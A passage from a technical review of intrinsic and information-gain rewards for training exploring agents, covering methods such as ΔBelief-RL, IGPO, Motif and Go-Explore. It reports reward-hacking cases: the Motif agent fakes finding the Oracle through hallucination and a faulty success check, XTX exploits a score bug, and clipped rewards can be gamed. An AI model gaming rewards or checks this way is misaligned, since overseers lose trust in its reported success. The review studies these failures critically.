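| Open a cabinet | 1/12 | 1.66 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Look at the toaster | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe two useful properties of this measure in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. The expected gain is never negative if the agent updates its belief correctly. The gains in an episode add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so an agent can't earn more by spreading one discovery over many steps.

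But the gain from a single observation can be negative, even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose an overconfident agent gives drawer 1 a 90% probability of holding the knife and each of five other places 2%. It opens drawer 1 and finds no knife. Each of the other places now has a probability of 20%, and the entropy has risen from 0.49 to 1.61 nats. So the agent receives a reward of −1.12, even though it has learned something important.

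A designer who knows where the knife is can avoid this by tracking only the probability of the true answer. If the knife is in cabinet 3, that probability rose from 0.02 to 0.2, and the logarithm of the ratio gives a large positive reward of 2.30. This measure scores individual episodes differently from the drop in entropy, but the two have the same expected value when averaged over all the places the knife might be, weighted by the agent's belief.

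Caron and colleagues instead apply information gain to the environment's rules. Those rules stay the same across episodes, so the bonus fades to zero as the agent learns them. A hidden fact such as the knife's location changes with every episode, so a reward for finding it out fades within one episode but returns in the next, however well trained the agent is.

Caron and colleagues point to earlier work that also interprets count-based bonuses as information gain, for an agent that is learning how often each observation occurs. A novelty bonus therefore rewards the agent for learning which observations are common, rather than where the knife is.

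### Reading a belief from token probabilities

A training program has to extract a belief from a language model, because the model does not maintain a list of places with probabilities. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) does this in the game of Twenty Questions. Its method, ΔBelief-RL, needs only the probability that the model assigns to the secret word.

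After each answer, the program takes the transcript so far, adds the words "Is the secret", and computes the probability that the model would continue with the secret word. The model writes nothing at this point, and the game carries on as before. If $b_t$ is this probability after turn $t$, the turn's belief change is

$$\Delta_t = \log\left(\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}\right)$$

Suppose the probability of the secret word starts at 0.001, rises to 0.01 after one question, and reaches 0.2 after the next. The rewards are $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and $\log 20 \approx 3.00$. They add up to 5.30, which is the logarithm of the total 200-fold increase. If the rewards were differences in probability instead, they would be 0.009 and 0.19, so the first question would earn almost nothing even though it made the secret word ten times as probable.

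The full reward for a turn combines the belief change with the outcome of the game:

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max(\Delta_t,\, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

A win is worth 2, and the penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The "max" clips the belief reward at zero. If the probability fell from 0.2 to 0.05, the unclipped change would be −1.39, but the agent would get no belief reward for that turn. Auzina and colleagues chose this because large negative values could outweigh the outcome reward and destabilize training. Clipping did best among the options they compared, but the rewards no longer add up to the overall change, so an agent can gain reward by letting its belief fall and rise again.

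The program also assigns credit to each turn rather than to the whole game. It plays 16 games with the same secret word and compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other games. A good question can therefore earn a positive advantage even if the agent loses the game. The comparison is rough because games can be at different stages by the same turn. For example, an agent that is already 90% sure of the word can gain at most 0.11 from another question, however well it has played.

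### Does belief in the right answer track progress?

Before training with this reward, Auzina and colleagues checked whether it was related to winning. They took games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played and measured the probability that two small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, assigned to the secret word as they read the transcripts. This probability rose as the games went on, and it rose more in games that ended in a win.

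In a second check, the agent wrote eight candidate questions at every turn. A program obtained the answer to each and kept the question that raised the belief most. Success improved for all three models tested. The method cannot be used in a real game because it requires knowing the secret, but the result is good evidence that questions with a high belief reward help the agent win.

### Results on Twenty Questions

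The training had two stages. The models first imitated 8,918 turns from games by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then practised by reinforcement learning on 1,000 secret words, with Qwen3-14B answering their questions. The test used 433 other words. The comparison agent, StarPO, is a version of GRPO that learns from the outcome of the whole game, with a similar penalty for long games:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
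|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Outcome reward alone | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| With the belief reward | 24.8% | 33.7% |

Another table in the paper gives 35.7% for the larger model, without an explanation of the difference. By either figure, the belief reward roughly doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's gain from reinforcement learning. Agents with the belief reward also learned faster to stop repeating questions and to finish in fewer turns. Unlike the StarPO agents, they also received credit turn by turn, so the table shows the combined effect of both changes.

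Auzina and colleagues stress that both of their agents beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters and won 14.4% of games. This is stronger evidence for the benefit of practice at the game than for the benefit of the belief reward, because the small agents trained on outcomes alone also beat DeepSeek-V3.2.

A weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 worked best. Training was also stable at 0.05 but collapsed at 0.5 or more, probably because the belief changes were large, ranging from about −22 to 24. At a weight of 0.1, the largest change adds 2.4 to the reward, roughly as much as winning the game. At 0.5, it adds 12, six times as much as a win.

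### Transfer to other tasks

To test whether this kind of reward teaches an agent only to play Twenty Questions against one particular answerer, Auzina and colleagues changed the answerer, the length of the game and finally the task. The 4-billion-parameter agent still won 31.2% and 37.6% of games when much larger models answered the questions. When they raised the limit from 20 to 50 questions, its lead over StarPO grew to 26 percentage points.

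They then tried tasks that the agents had not trained on. These are the leads over StarPO in single-attempt success, in percentage points:

| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the city the user lives in | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Find the murderer among five suspects | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Find the fault behind a customer's complaint | 5.1 | 11.1 |

The printed examples suggest what the agents had learned. When the city was Ujjain in India, the StarPO agent went through Indian states one at a time and needed 16 questions. The agent with the belief reward asked what the city was known for and needed nine. In a customer-service case about a car that shook while idling, the agent with the belief reward worked through the engine's parts and identified the worn engine mount on its tenth question. The StarPO agent got stuck guessing the make and model of the car and failed. These examples don't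 show how common the difference is. The transfer results are the best reason to think that the agent learned something general about asking questions from the reward. In all these tasks, the agent questions a simulated respondent, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks such as searching a kitchen or a website.

### The same reward for search agents

Several methods apply this idea to agents that answer questions by searching for documents. In the earliest of them here, IGPO, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, compute how probable the agent finds the true answer $a$ before and after each search. With $h_t$ as the transcript after turn $t$ and $L$ as the number of tokens in the answer, the reward is

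$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\log\frac{\Pr(a \mid h_t)}{\Pr(a \mid h_{t-1})}$$

Dividing by $L$ stops long answers from producing larger rewards than short ones. To get these probabilities, the program inserts the statement that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the true answer. One extra pass through the model covers all the turns at once, so the calculation lengthens each training step by less than 0.02%.

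IGPO keeps negative rewards unclipped. It normalizes the information rewards and the outcome rewards separately within each group so that neither dominates the other. Each turn then receives its own reward plus those of all later turns, so a search that reveals nothing about the answer by itself can still get credit for making the next search possible.

Wang and colleagues tested IGPO on seven sets of questions, scoring the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the true answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose from 51.9 with GRPO to 60.2 with IGPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 32.3 to 48.9 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model more often produced groups in which every attempt got the same score. GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but IGPO can still learn from differences between turns.

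Training on the information reward alone gave scores of 53.5 and 34.6, slightly better than training on outcomes alone. This shows that training did not collapse on these tasks, and that an agent that became more likely to give the true answer also answered better. It does not establish Wang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the reward is not open to reward hacking. Scores were much higher with both rewards, which suggests that neither can replace the other.

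Later methods reuse the signal in other ways. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) samples a branching tree of searches and uses the gain to decide which branches to extend, so more training data comes from promising searches. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) keeps IGPO's reward but changes how training uses it to update the model. In *TIPS* (2026), Xie and colleagues report that a related turn-level reward improved exact matches by 11.8% over PPO.

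### Scoring evidence with a frozen model

IGPO computes its reward from the probabilities of the model being trained, so the measure changes as the model does. The reward also depends on what the agent writes as well as what it finds, because the transcript includes the agent's reasoning. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) instead uses a frozen copy of the original model, whose only input is the question and the documents the agent has read. The reward is the rise in the log-probability that this copy assigns to the true answer.

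The task is simpler than web search. The agent gets a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document, and chooses what to read from a fixed pool in at most three turns. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the information reward. On the same 0–100 scale, these were the F1 scores:

| | Training step 50 | Training step 200 |
|---|---|---|
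| GRPO | 43.0 | 0.0 |
| CIGPO | 42.9 | 51.8 |

At step 50 the two agents were performing equally well, so the information reward had not made the agent learn faster. The difference came afterwards, when the GRPO agent began to write answers in the wrong format, each of which earned −2. Once every attempt in every group earned −2, all the advantages were zero and the agent could not recover. The CIGPO agent still received different rewards for reading different documents, which kept its training going.

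Dou acknowledges that the experiment establishes little. Each method had one training run, and limited hardware restricted each group to two attempts. Two badly formatted answers are therefore enough to erase a group's signal, so the small groups may partly explain the collapse. Dou also suggests that the specific signal may matter less than having some reward that varies between attempts. The experiment doesn't test another varying reward, so it can't separate the benefit of measuring information from the benefit of avoiding ties. Exact matches also fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, while F1 kept rising.

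### Beliefs from groups of sampled answers

Following one answer text has a weakness when there are many ways to say the same thing. A model might be certain that the answer is Einstein and still give a low probability to the exact words "He is Albert Einstein". InfoReasoner, the method of Hu, Dai and colleagues, builds a belief over meanings instead:

1. The model writes 12 answers to the question without evidence and 12 with the documents it has retrieved.
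2. A second model checks whether pairs of answers imply each other, and a program puts those that do into the same group.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, which gives a belief over groups.

One of their questions asks in which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. The band is Buzzcocks, and the expected answer is Bolton. Suppose that before searching, the model gives Manchester 50%, London 30% and Bolton 20%, and that a misleading page then changes these to 95% for Manchester and 5% for Bolton. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.20 nats, a gain of 0.83, although the agent is now more confident in the wrong answer.

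Hu, Dai and colleagues recognize this problem, so their training reward is the change in the log-probability of the group that contains the true answer, rather than the drop in entropy. In the example, this reward is $\log(0.05/0.20) \approx -1.39$, a penalty.

They also measured how much the documents about *Love Bites* contributed. One names the band, and the other gives the place where Buzzcocks formed. The two documents together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. A reward that scores each document on its own would therefore undervalue the search that identified the band. IGPO handles this case by passing later rewards back to earlier turns. InfoReasoner averages the gains over an attempt's searches and adds the average to the attempt's overall score.

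On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter InfoReasoner agent gave the exact answer 34.6% of the time with the best of five weights on the information reward, compared with 29.9% when the weight was zero. All five weights gave higher accuracy than zero, but with no clear pattern. Accuracy was 32.7% at a weight of 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 34.6% at 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1.0. The average over the five is 32.2%, so a gain of two to three points may be a fairer estimate than the 4.7 points at the best weight.

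### Which methods need the right answer?

The methods differ in whose belief they measure and how, but less in what they need to know:

| Method | What it measures | What it needs in training |
|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | the agent's probability for the secret word after each reply | the secret word |
| IGPO | the agent's probability for the answer text after each search | the true answer |
| CIGPO | a frozen model's probability for the answer text after each document | the true answer and the frozen model |
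| InfoReasoner | the agent's probability for the group of correct answers, with and without evidence | the true answer, repeated sampling and a model that compares meanings |

InfoReasoner still needs the true answer to find the correct group, even though Hu, Dai and colleagues emphasize that they compute the reward from the model's own outputs. Like IGPO and CIGPO, it doesn't need people to mark which documents are useful. The entropy version doesn't need the true answer, but it would have rewarded the misleading page about Manchester.

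The information reward needs the true answer only during training, so the finished agent works without it. In question answering, the outcome reward already compares the agent's answer with the true one, so the information reward requires no extra data. A text game such as ALFWorld keeps track of where the knife is, and a designer could use that location as the hidden fact.

The restriction matters when a program can check for success but there is no single correct answer to compare with. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and a user may be happy with any of several holiday plans. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in one reference solution could make the agent's solutions less varied in such cases. Wang and colleagues say that IGPO does not yet extend to settings such as open-ended research, where nobody has the answer in advance.

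*InfoPO* (2026) computes its information reward without a reference answer. It is for agents that must question users whose requests are incomplete. After the user replies, the program compares the probabilities of the agent's next action with the reply visible and with it hidden. The more the reply changes these probabilities, the higher the reward for the question that prompted it. On average, this reward equals the information that the reply carries about the agent's next action.

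However, a reply can change what the agent does without improving it. If a user mistakenly says that their flight is on Tuesday, the agent's next search changes as much as it would after a correct reply. InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the outcome reward, and gives the information reward more weight when the outcomes in a group are too similar to learn from. It doesn't need a reference answer, but it relies on the outcome reward to tell good changes from bad ones.

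### When the model's beliefs are wrong

All of these rewards depend on the model's probabilities being well calibrated. For example, the things to which it gives a probability of 20% should turn out to be true about 20% of the time. Poor calibration distorts the reward in several ways.

An agent that fails to take in a reply gets no reward for a good question, as in the information self-locking that Zou and colleagues describe. A frozen reference model makes the reward more stable but makes this problem permanent, since a document that the reference model can't interpret will never produce a reward, even after the agent has learned to use it.

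Logarithms add another difficulty, because changes between very small probabilities can earn large rewards. Raising the probability of the secret word from one in a trillion to one in a billion earns 6.9, more than the 4.6 for going from 1% to certainty. Yet the agent is practically no closer to guessing the word, and there is little reason to expect a language model to distinguish such tiny probabilities accurately. The belief changes of up to 24 that Auzina and colleagues observed correspond to a factor of more than 20 billion, so some of their rewards must have come from changes in such tiny probabilities.

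The wording of the prompt also affects the measured probability. In ΔBelief-RL, the model could continue "Is the secret" with a guess or with a question about a category, such as "something alive", so the probability of the secret word depends partly on how likely the model is to guess at that moment. A rise late in the game might partly reflect the model becoming more likely to guess rather than new knowledge.

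Auzina and colleagues expect their method to work better as models become better calibrated. Their evidence is that after training with ΔBelief-RL, the 4-billion-parameter model's belief in the right word rose faster during a game, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's belief changed about as much as before training. But compared with outcome reward alone, ΔBelief-RL raised the smaller model's success rate by 8.3 points, nearly as much as the larger model's 9.4. A faster rise in belief also doesn't show better calibration, because measuring calibration requires checking wrong guesses as well as right ones.

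In Dou's data, the total gain averaged 4.06 for attempts with a correct answer and 2.10 for well-formatted attempts with a wrong one. The gain therefore carried some information about success, but Dou notes that easier questions could produce the same pattern. Attempts with a badly formatted answer averaged 2.97, more than the well-formatted wrong ones, because the agent is rewarded for reading useful documents regardless of what it then does with them.

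## Can a language model judge which events are worth exploring?

A novelty bonus does not depend on whether an event is useful, and most information-gain rewards require the true answer. A designer can instead ask a language model which events look useful and reward the agent for bringing them about. The model's training text includes everyday facts that help with this judgment, such as that knives are usually in drawers and that a key may open a door.

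In most of this work, the language model only supplies the reward, and a much smaller neural network chooses the actions. The results therefore apply only indirectly to language-model agents, which already have much of the knowledge used to set the reward.

### Turning preferences into a reward

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built the best-known reward of this kind for NetHack, where most of the dungeon is out of sight at any moment. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of its screens. Motif treats these messages as captions of events and works in three phases:

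1. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, reads 500,000 pairs of messages and picks the one that suggests more progress in the game, or neither.
2. A small network learns to give each message a value $r$ that reproduces those choices.
3. The agent, another small network, trains with PPO on a reward based on these values, with or without the task's own reward.

The second phase assumes that the chance of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ depends on the difference between their values:

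$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If "The door opens." has a value of 1.5 and "It's solid stone." has a value of 0, the formula gives an 82% chance that the language model prefers the first message. Training adjusts the values to fit the recorded choices, and moves two values closer together when the language model picked neither message.

The program then converts the value of a message $m$ into a reward:

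$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and the threshold $\epsilon$ removes the lower half of the values. The agent receives a message's full value the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third, so even endless repetition yields only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this reduction for repeats, the agent fell into loops, because the language model rated using armour and weapons highly but the agent's controls did not allow it.

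### What the agents achieved

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. Two harder tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with only the task reward never succeeded, nor did agents that also had a novelty bonus called random network distillation. Agents with Motif's reward made substantial progress on both tasks, even without the task reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with Motif's reward learned faster, but agents with the novelty bonus performed better in the end.

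The language model's judgement mattered in these experiments. A version that gave every message a value of 1 was not competitive with Motif. Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model play the game directly, and it made no progress, although they did little to refine its prompt.

Part of the knowledge came from the designers, whose standard prompt mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as ways to raise the score. Motif still performed well on the score task without these hints, but adding them improved the results considerably. With a prompt that favoured gold, the agent collected 106% more gold than with no hints, and a prompt that favoured combat led to 150% more kills. A successor, *MaestroMotif* (2024), collects a separate set of preferences for each skill the agent should learn.

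Motif's reward also discouraged some behaviour that players would find odd. The agent starts the game with a pet, and killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games. The rate was 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward alone, though it varied widely between training runs.

### The hallucinated Oracle

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent gets 50 points for standing next to her and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but with both rewards, Motif succeeded in about 30% of episodes. However, when Klissarov and colleagues looked at the games, they found the agent almost never left the first level.

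Instead, the agent stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. While a character hallucinates, NetHack displays monsters as other creatures from anywhere in the game. The agent then approached a monster and did not fight it, even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived long enough, the game sometimes displayed the monster as the Oracle. The test for success was based on how nearby characters appear, so the task was marked complete.

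The task reward alone did not produce this behaviour because an agent with no other reward had almost no chance of completing the whole sequence by luck. It would have had to survive, find and kill the right monster, eat it and then avoid attacking another, all without feedback. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, but on its own it gave the agent no reason to stand peacefully beside a disguised monster, which it would normally have attacked.

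With both rewards, the agent had the skills to reach a false Oracle and a large incentive to keep doing so. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and Motif's reward by 0.1, so a success was worth 500. A message that Motif scored three standard deviations above the average was worth 0.3, so the agent lost very little reward by leaving the monster alone.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards lead to bad behaviour when combined, even though each leads to good behaviour alone. The description fits Motif's reward better than the task reward, whose success check was faulty from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never became capable enough to exploit the fault, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that the reward was sound.

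Two further experiments show that the result depended on the success check and the wording of the prompt. When the researchers counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, Motif still found the real Oracle, but less often. When they kept the original check and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle as intended. The new wording had changed the language model's preferences, which changed the reward. The 30% success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well Motif explores.

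### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained on the game's score for a billion steps, but a designer who already has such an informative reward has less need for an intrinsic one. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONI, a system that removes the need to collect messages in advance. A language model labels messages from the agent's own games while the agent trains.

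The agent plays far faster than a language model can read. Llama 3.1 8B labelled about 810,000 messages during two billion steps of play, or roughly 0.04% of the observations. The agent does not wait for the labels, so the program needs a way to reward messages that have none. Zheng and colleagues compared three:

| Version | What the language model decides | Reward for a new message |
|---|---|---|
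| Retrieval | whether a message is helpful | the stored label if the same text has one, otherwise 0 |
| Classification | whether a message is helpful | 1 if a small network thinks it more likely helpful than not, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | which of two messages is better | a value learned from the preferences, as in Motif |

Suppose the language model has labelled "You kill the newt!" as helpful but has not yet labelled "You kill the gecko!". Retrieval gives no reward for the gecko message. Classification can give the full reward because the messages are similar. Ranking can also give more for a rare treasure than for a few gold pieces. All three versions divide the reward by the cube of the count, as Motif does.

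Classification matched Motif on the score task and both staircase tasks, and did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. Retrieval did almost as well as classification. Ranking brought no clear benefit, perhaps because the agents saw only the early part of the game, where a few messages recur often. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval's performance on the Oracle task fell sharply, while classification did about as well as before.

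Zheng and colleagues also trained agents without any reward from the game and measured their experience level, dungeon level, gold and number of places visited. Classification beat Motif on three of the four measures. Its results on the Oracle task are harder to interpret because the researchers kept the task despite its known loophole, so some successes may be hallucinated.

### How much does the language model add?

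ELLM-BoW, a much simpler reward, did almost as well as Motif and ONI on the four main tasks. It represents a message and a written goal by the sums of their word embeddings and gives a higher reward when the two are similar, without any assessment of what the event means. When Zheng and colleagues stopped dividing the reward by the episode count, ELLM-BoW's success rate fell to zero on all three tasks with rare rewards. Much of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from rewarding messages with the right vocabulary and giving little reward for repeats.

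The language model made a clear difference when the goal excluded something. Zheng and colleagues wanted one agent to collect gold without fighting and another to fight without collecting gold. The two agents behaved almost identically under ELLM-BoW, because their goals shared so many words, but under ONI one concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

Other methods combine a language model's knowledge with a novelty bonus. In *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) observe that most new things are irrelevant to the task. Their method, iLLM, gives a language model a description of what the agent has done. The model generates actions and compresses the history, and iLLM uses the results to guide curiosity. They report that iLLM learned from fewer steps than earlier curiosity methods in text-based grid worlds, Atari games and two other game environments.

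The evidence for combining a language model's ratings with a novelty bonus is sometimes thin. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) had Llama 3.2 rate from 0 to 10 how much each new view helped an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They conclude that adding these ratings to a novelty bonus significantly improved performance, but they ran each version only three times, and the runs do not show a clear advantage for either. With novelty alone, one agent often scored around 0.7, one scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and one learned nothing. With the ratings, two agents scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and the third stayed below 0.2.

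### What a caption leaves out

Motif's language model receives two lines of text, without the map, the agent's health or any earlier events. It also cannot judge the large majority of screens, because they show no message. Some of its preferences were mistaken. "It's a wall." was among the highest-valued messages, and longer messages tended to get higher values regardless of their content. In one comparison, the language model preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but the message described a staircase going up.

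A caption can't show what an event means for a particular agent. In the knife game, a message that drawer 1 is empty looks like a failure, and a judge needs the search history to recognise it as informative. ONI's prompt excludes such cases by design, because it defines "helpful" as helping to win the game, not as informing the player. The resulting reward favours visible progress and encourages exploration only where an event, such as a door opening, usually leads to progress.

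Rewarding events that a language model judges worth exploring has an advantage over rewarding novelty in a game as large as NetHack, where an agent could spend its whole training looking at new but useless things. This approach is less suited to tasks that consist mainly of ruling out possibilities.

### Judging the steps of language-model agents

In 2026, several groups used a language model's judgement to train another language model. Their judges read more than a single caption, and they mostly assess whether an action was useful. (*Rewarding the Rare* is an exception: *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) has a judge group solutions to reasoning problems by strategy, and gives extra credit to correct solutions with a rare one.)

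Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, found that the benefit depends on what the judge has to answer. They used JEV, a model that returns probabilities for given answers instead of writing text. After each training episode, JEV saw the whole transcript and scored every action. The program compared the scores within each group of attempts and added the differences to GRPO's ordinary advantages. The agent was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters:

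| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome and "will the task succeed after this action?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome and "did this action help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When the whole transcript is visible, the question about success has nearly the same answer for every action in an episode. In recorded ALFWorld games, JEV scored actions that completed a sub-goal 0.63 on average and actions that changed nothing 0.58. When the question was whether the action helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30, and this wider gap gives the agent much more to learn from.

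JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. It often put an unheated mug on the table when the task required heating it first. But a model that acts poorly can still be a useful judge, because after the episode it can identify heating the mug as a step that made success possible. Hindsight may work less well for judging searches, because sensibly checking a drawer that turns out to be empty contributes nothing visible to the final result. Liu and colleagues grouped these checks with all the other actions that neither completed a sub-goal nor left everything unchanged, so their averages don't show how JEV judged them.

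In another system, RLAnything, the judge learns along with the agent. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, had a 14-billion-parameter model judge each step of a 7-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld three times. Each verdict $S_j$ is 1 for a good step and −1 for an error or a lack of progress. The reward for the step adds the average verdict to the episode's outcome $O$, which is 1 or −1:

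$$R = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_j$$

Training with a fixed judge raised the agent's success on unfamiliar tasks from 44.9% to 59.3%, although the judge was right about individual steps only 47.0% of the time. Some of that gain must come from the outcome reward. Training the judge as well raised success to 61.8%, and adjusting task difficulty too raised it to 63.6%. With both changes, the judge's accuracy was 56.4%.

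The judge's own reward is $R \times S_j$, which can penalize it for approving a sensible but unlucky search. Suppose an agent looks in a likely drawer, finds nothing and later fails the task. If two verdicts on that step are positive and one is negative, $R$ is about −0.67. The negative verdict then gets a reward of 0.67 and each positive verdict gets −0.67, so the judge learns to mark the step as bad. If all three verdicts are positive, $R$ is zero and the judge learns nothing. Training can therefore never reinforce a positive verdict in a failed episode.

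Judges can also give scores that are too high. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses a judge to decide which unfinished attempts at repairing software to continue. While an agent is still exploring, the judge checks whether it is searching in the right files. The judge sometimes gave high scores to repetitive or poorly supported attempts, so the method also uses a simpler heuristic score to keep the ratings stable.

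A larger judge does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict its next observation in ALFWorld. A 235-billion-parameter judge gave high scores to some predictions that showed no real understanding of how the environment worked.

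## Can novelty guide an agent whose weights are not being trained?

Many agents run on a language model that gets no further training for the task. An intrinsic reward can't change how such an agent behaves, because there is no training step to use it. But a program can still record what is new and put that record in the prompt, as Park and colleagues did when they listed the unvisited cells, or use it to choose where the next attempt starts.

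### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, a family of algorithms known for solving Atari games with very rare rewards, is based on choosing where exploration starts. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) describes the two problems it addresses. In detachment, an agent forgets how to reach a promising place it has visited. In derailment, it starts experimenting before it has returned there.

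Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a promising state from the archive.
2. Return the agent to that state.
3. Let the agent explore from there for a limited number of steps.
4. Add any sufficiently new states to the archive.

Suppose an agent in the knife game finds the knife at step 45 of 50 and runs out of time. Normally, it would start over without the knife. With an archive, it can start its next attempt with the knife in hand and use all its steps to wash it and put it down.

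In the classic version, the program grouped similar states and stored a state if it belonged to a new group. Under one rule for the first step, the program chose a state with probability proportional to $1/\text{visits}(s)$, so a state with one visit was five times as likely to be chosen as a state with five. The agent then took random actions from the chosen state.

Tuyls, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games*, applied a related idea to the text adventures in Jericho. Their agent, XTX, trains its networks, but its design helps separate the value of returning to earlier states from the value of novelty. Each episode begins with a network that imitates the agent's best past episodes, chosen for high scores and short paths. Once the agent has matched the best score among those episodes, or has taken as many steps as the longest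 of them, a second network takes over. This network learns from the game's score plus a novelty bonus, which is high for actions that a helper network cannot predict from the text before and after them.

| | *Zork1*, average score | *Zork1*, best score | Average share of the maximum score, 12 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus throughout, no return phase | 44.1 | 105.0 | 28.4% |
| Return, then random actions | 34.1 | 52.3 | 49.2% |
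| Return, then novelty bonus (XTX) | 103.4 | 152.7 | 56.3% |

The first row is an example of derailment because the agent reached 105 points in its best episode but could not do so regularly. Over the 12 games, adding the return phase to an agent that had only the bonus gained about 28 percentage points, while adding the bonus to an agent that had only the return phase gained about 7. On *Zork1*, the agent needed both. Scores can also be misleading. XTX averaged 96.7 points on *Dragon*, which has a maximum score of 25, by exploiting an arithmetic bug.

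### Letting a language model run the archive

Intelligent Go-Explore needs no training. Lu and colleagues use GPT-4 to pick a state from the archive, choose actions from that state, and decide which new states are interesting enough to keep. The prompt also lists the actions the agent has already tried in the chosen state.

They removed these parts one at a time and measured success over 25 runs each. One task was to put one object next to another in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of the map. The other was a cooking game in TextWorld, where it sees only the current room:

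| | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 64% | 64% |
| No list of tried actions | 72% | 72% |
| Random actions | 24% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 4% | 0% |

The language model's choice of actions mattered most. The best agent without an archive scored 48% and 56% on the two tasks, 36 points below the full method on each. Compared with that agent, returning to random states gave no advantage in BabyAI and perhaps a 20-point advantage in the cooking game, a difference of only five runs.

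In a third game, TextWorld's version of Coin Collector, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method that found the coin. It kept returning to rooms with unexplored exits and stopped returning to rooms it had fully explored. Coin Collector suits novelty-seeking because the agent's main problem is finding a room it has not yet entered.

All the methods had the same number of steps, but Intelligent Go-Explore could also restore saved states in the simulator. Its success rate is the share of runs in which the search found a solution, not how often the agent would succeed in a single uninterrupted attempt.

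### Comparing several attempts from one state

A stored state does not show how the agent got there or why it then got stuck. GLoW, the method of Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, therefore also keeps the five best attempts in full. It ranks an attempt $\tau$ by the highest total score it reached at any point, where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$:

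$$v(\tau) = \max_t \sum_{j=1}^{t} r_j$$

An attempt that reaches 40 points and then loses 10 by dying still counts as 40. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the attempts and summarizes what they achieved, where they got stuck and which areas remain unexplored. It then picks an archived state that fits the summary, and the program replays the stored actions that led to it.

Kim and Hwang compare this choice with UCB's bonus for rarely tried options. The two can differ at a bottleneck, such as the troll that blocks the way out of a cellar in *Zork1*. After many failed attempts, a bonus based on visit counts would be small there, but a language model can infer that the troll guards something worth reaching.

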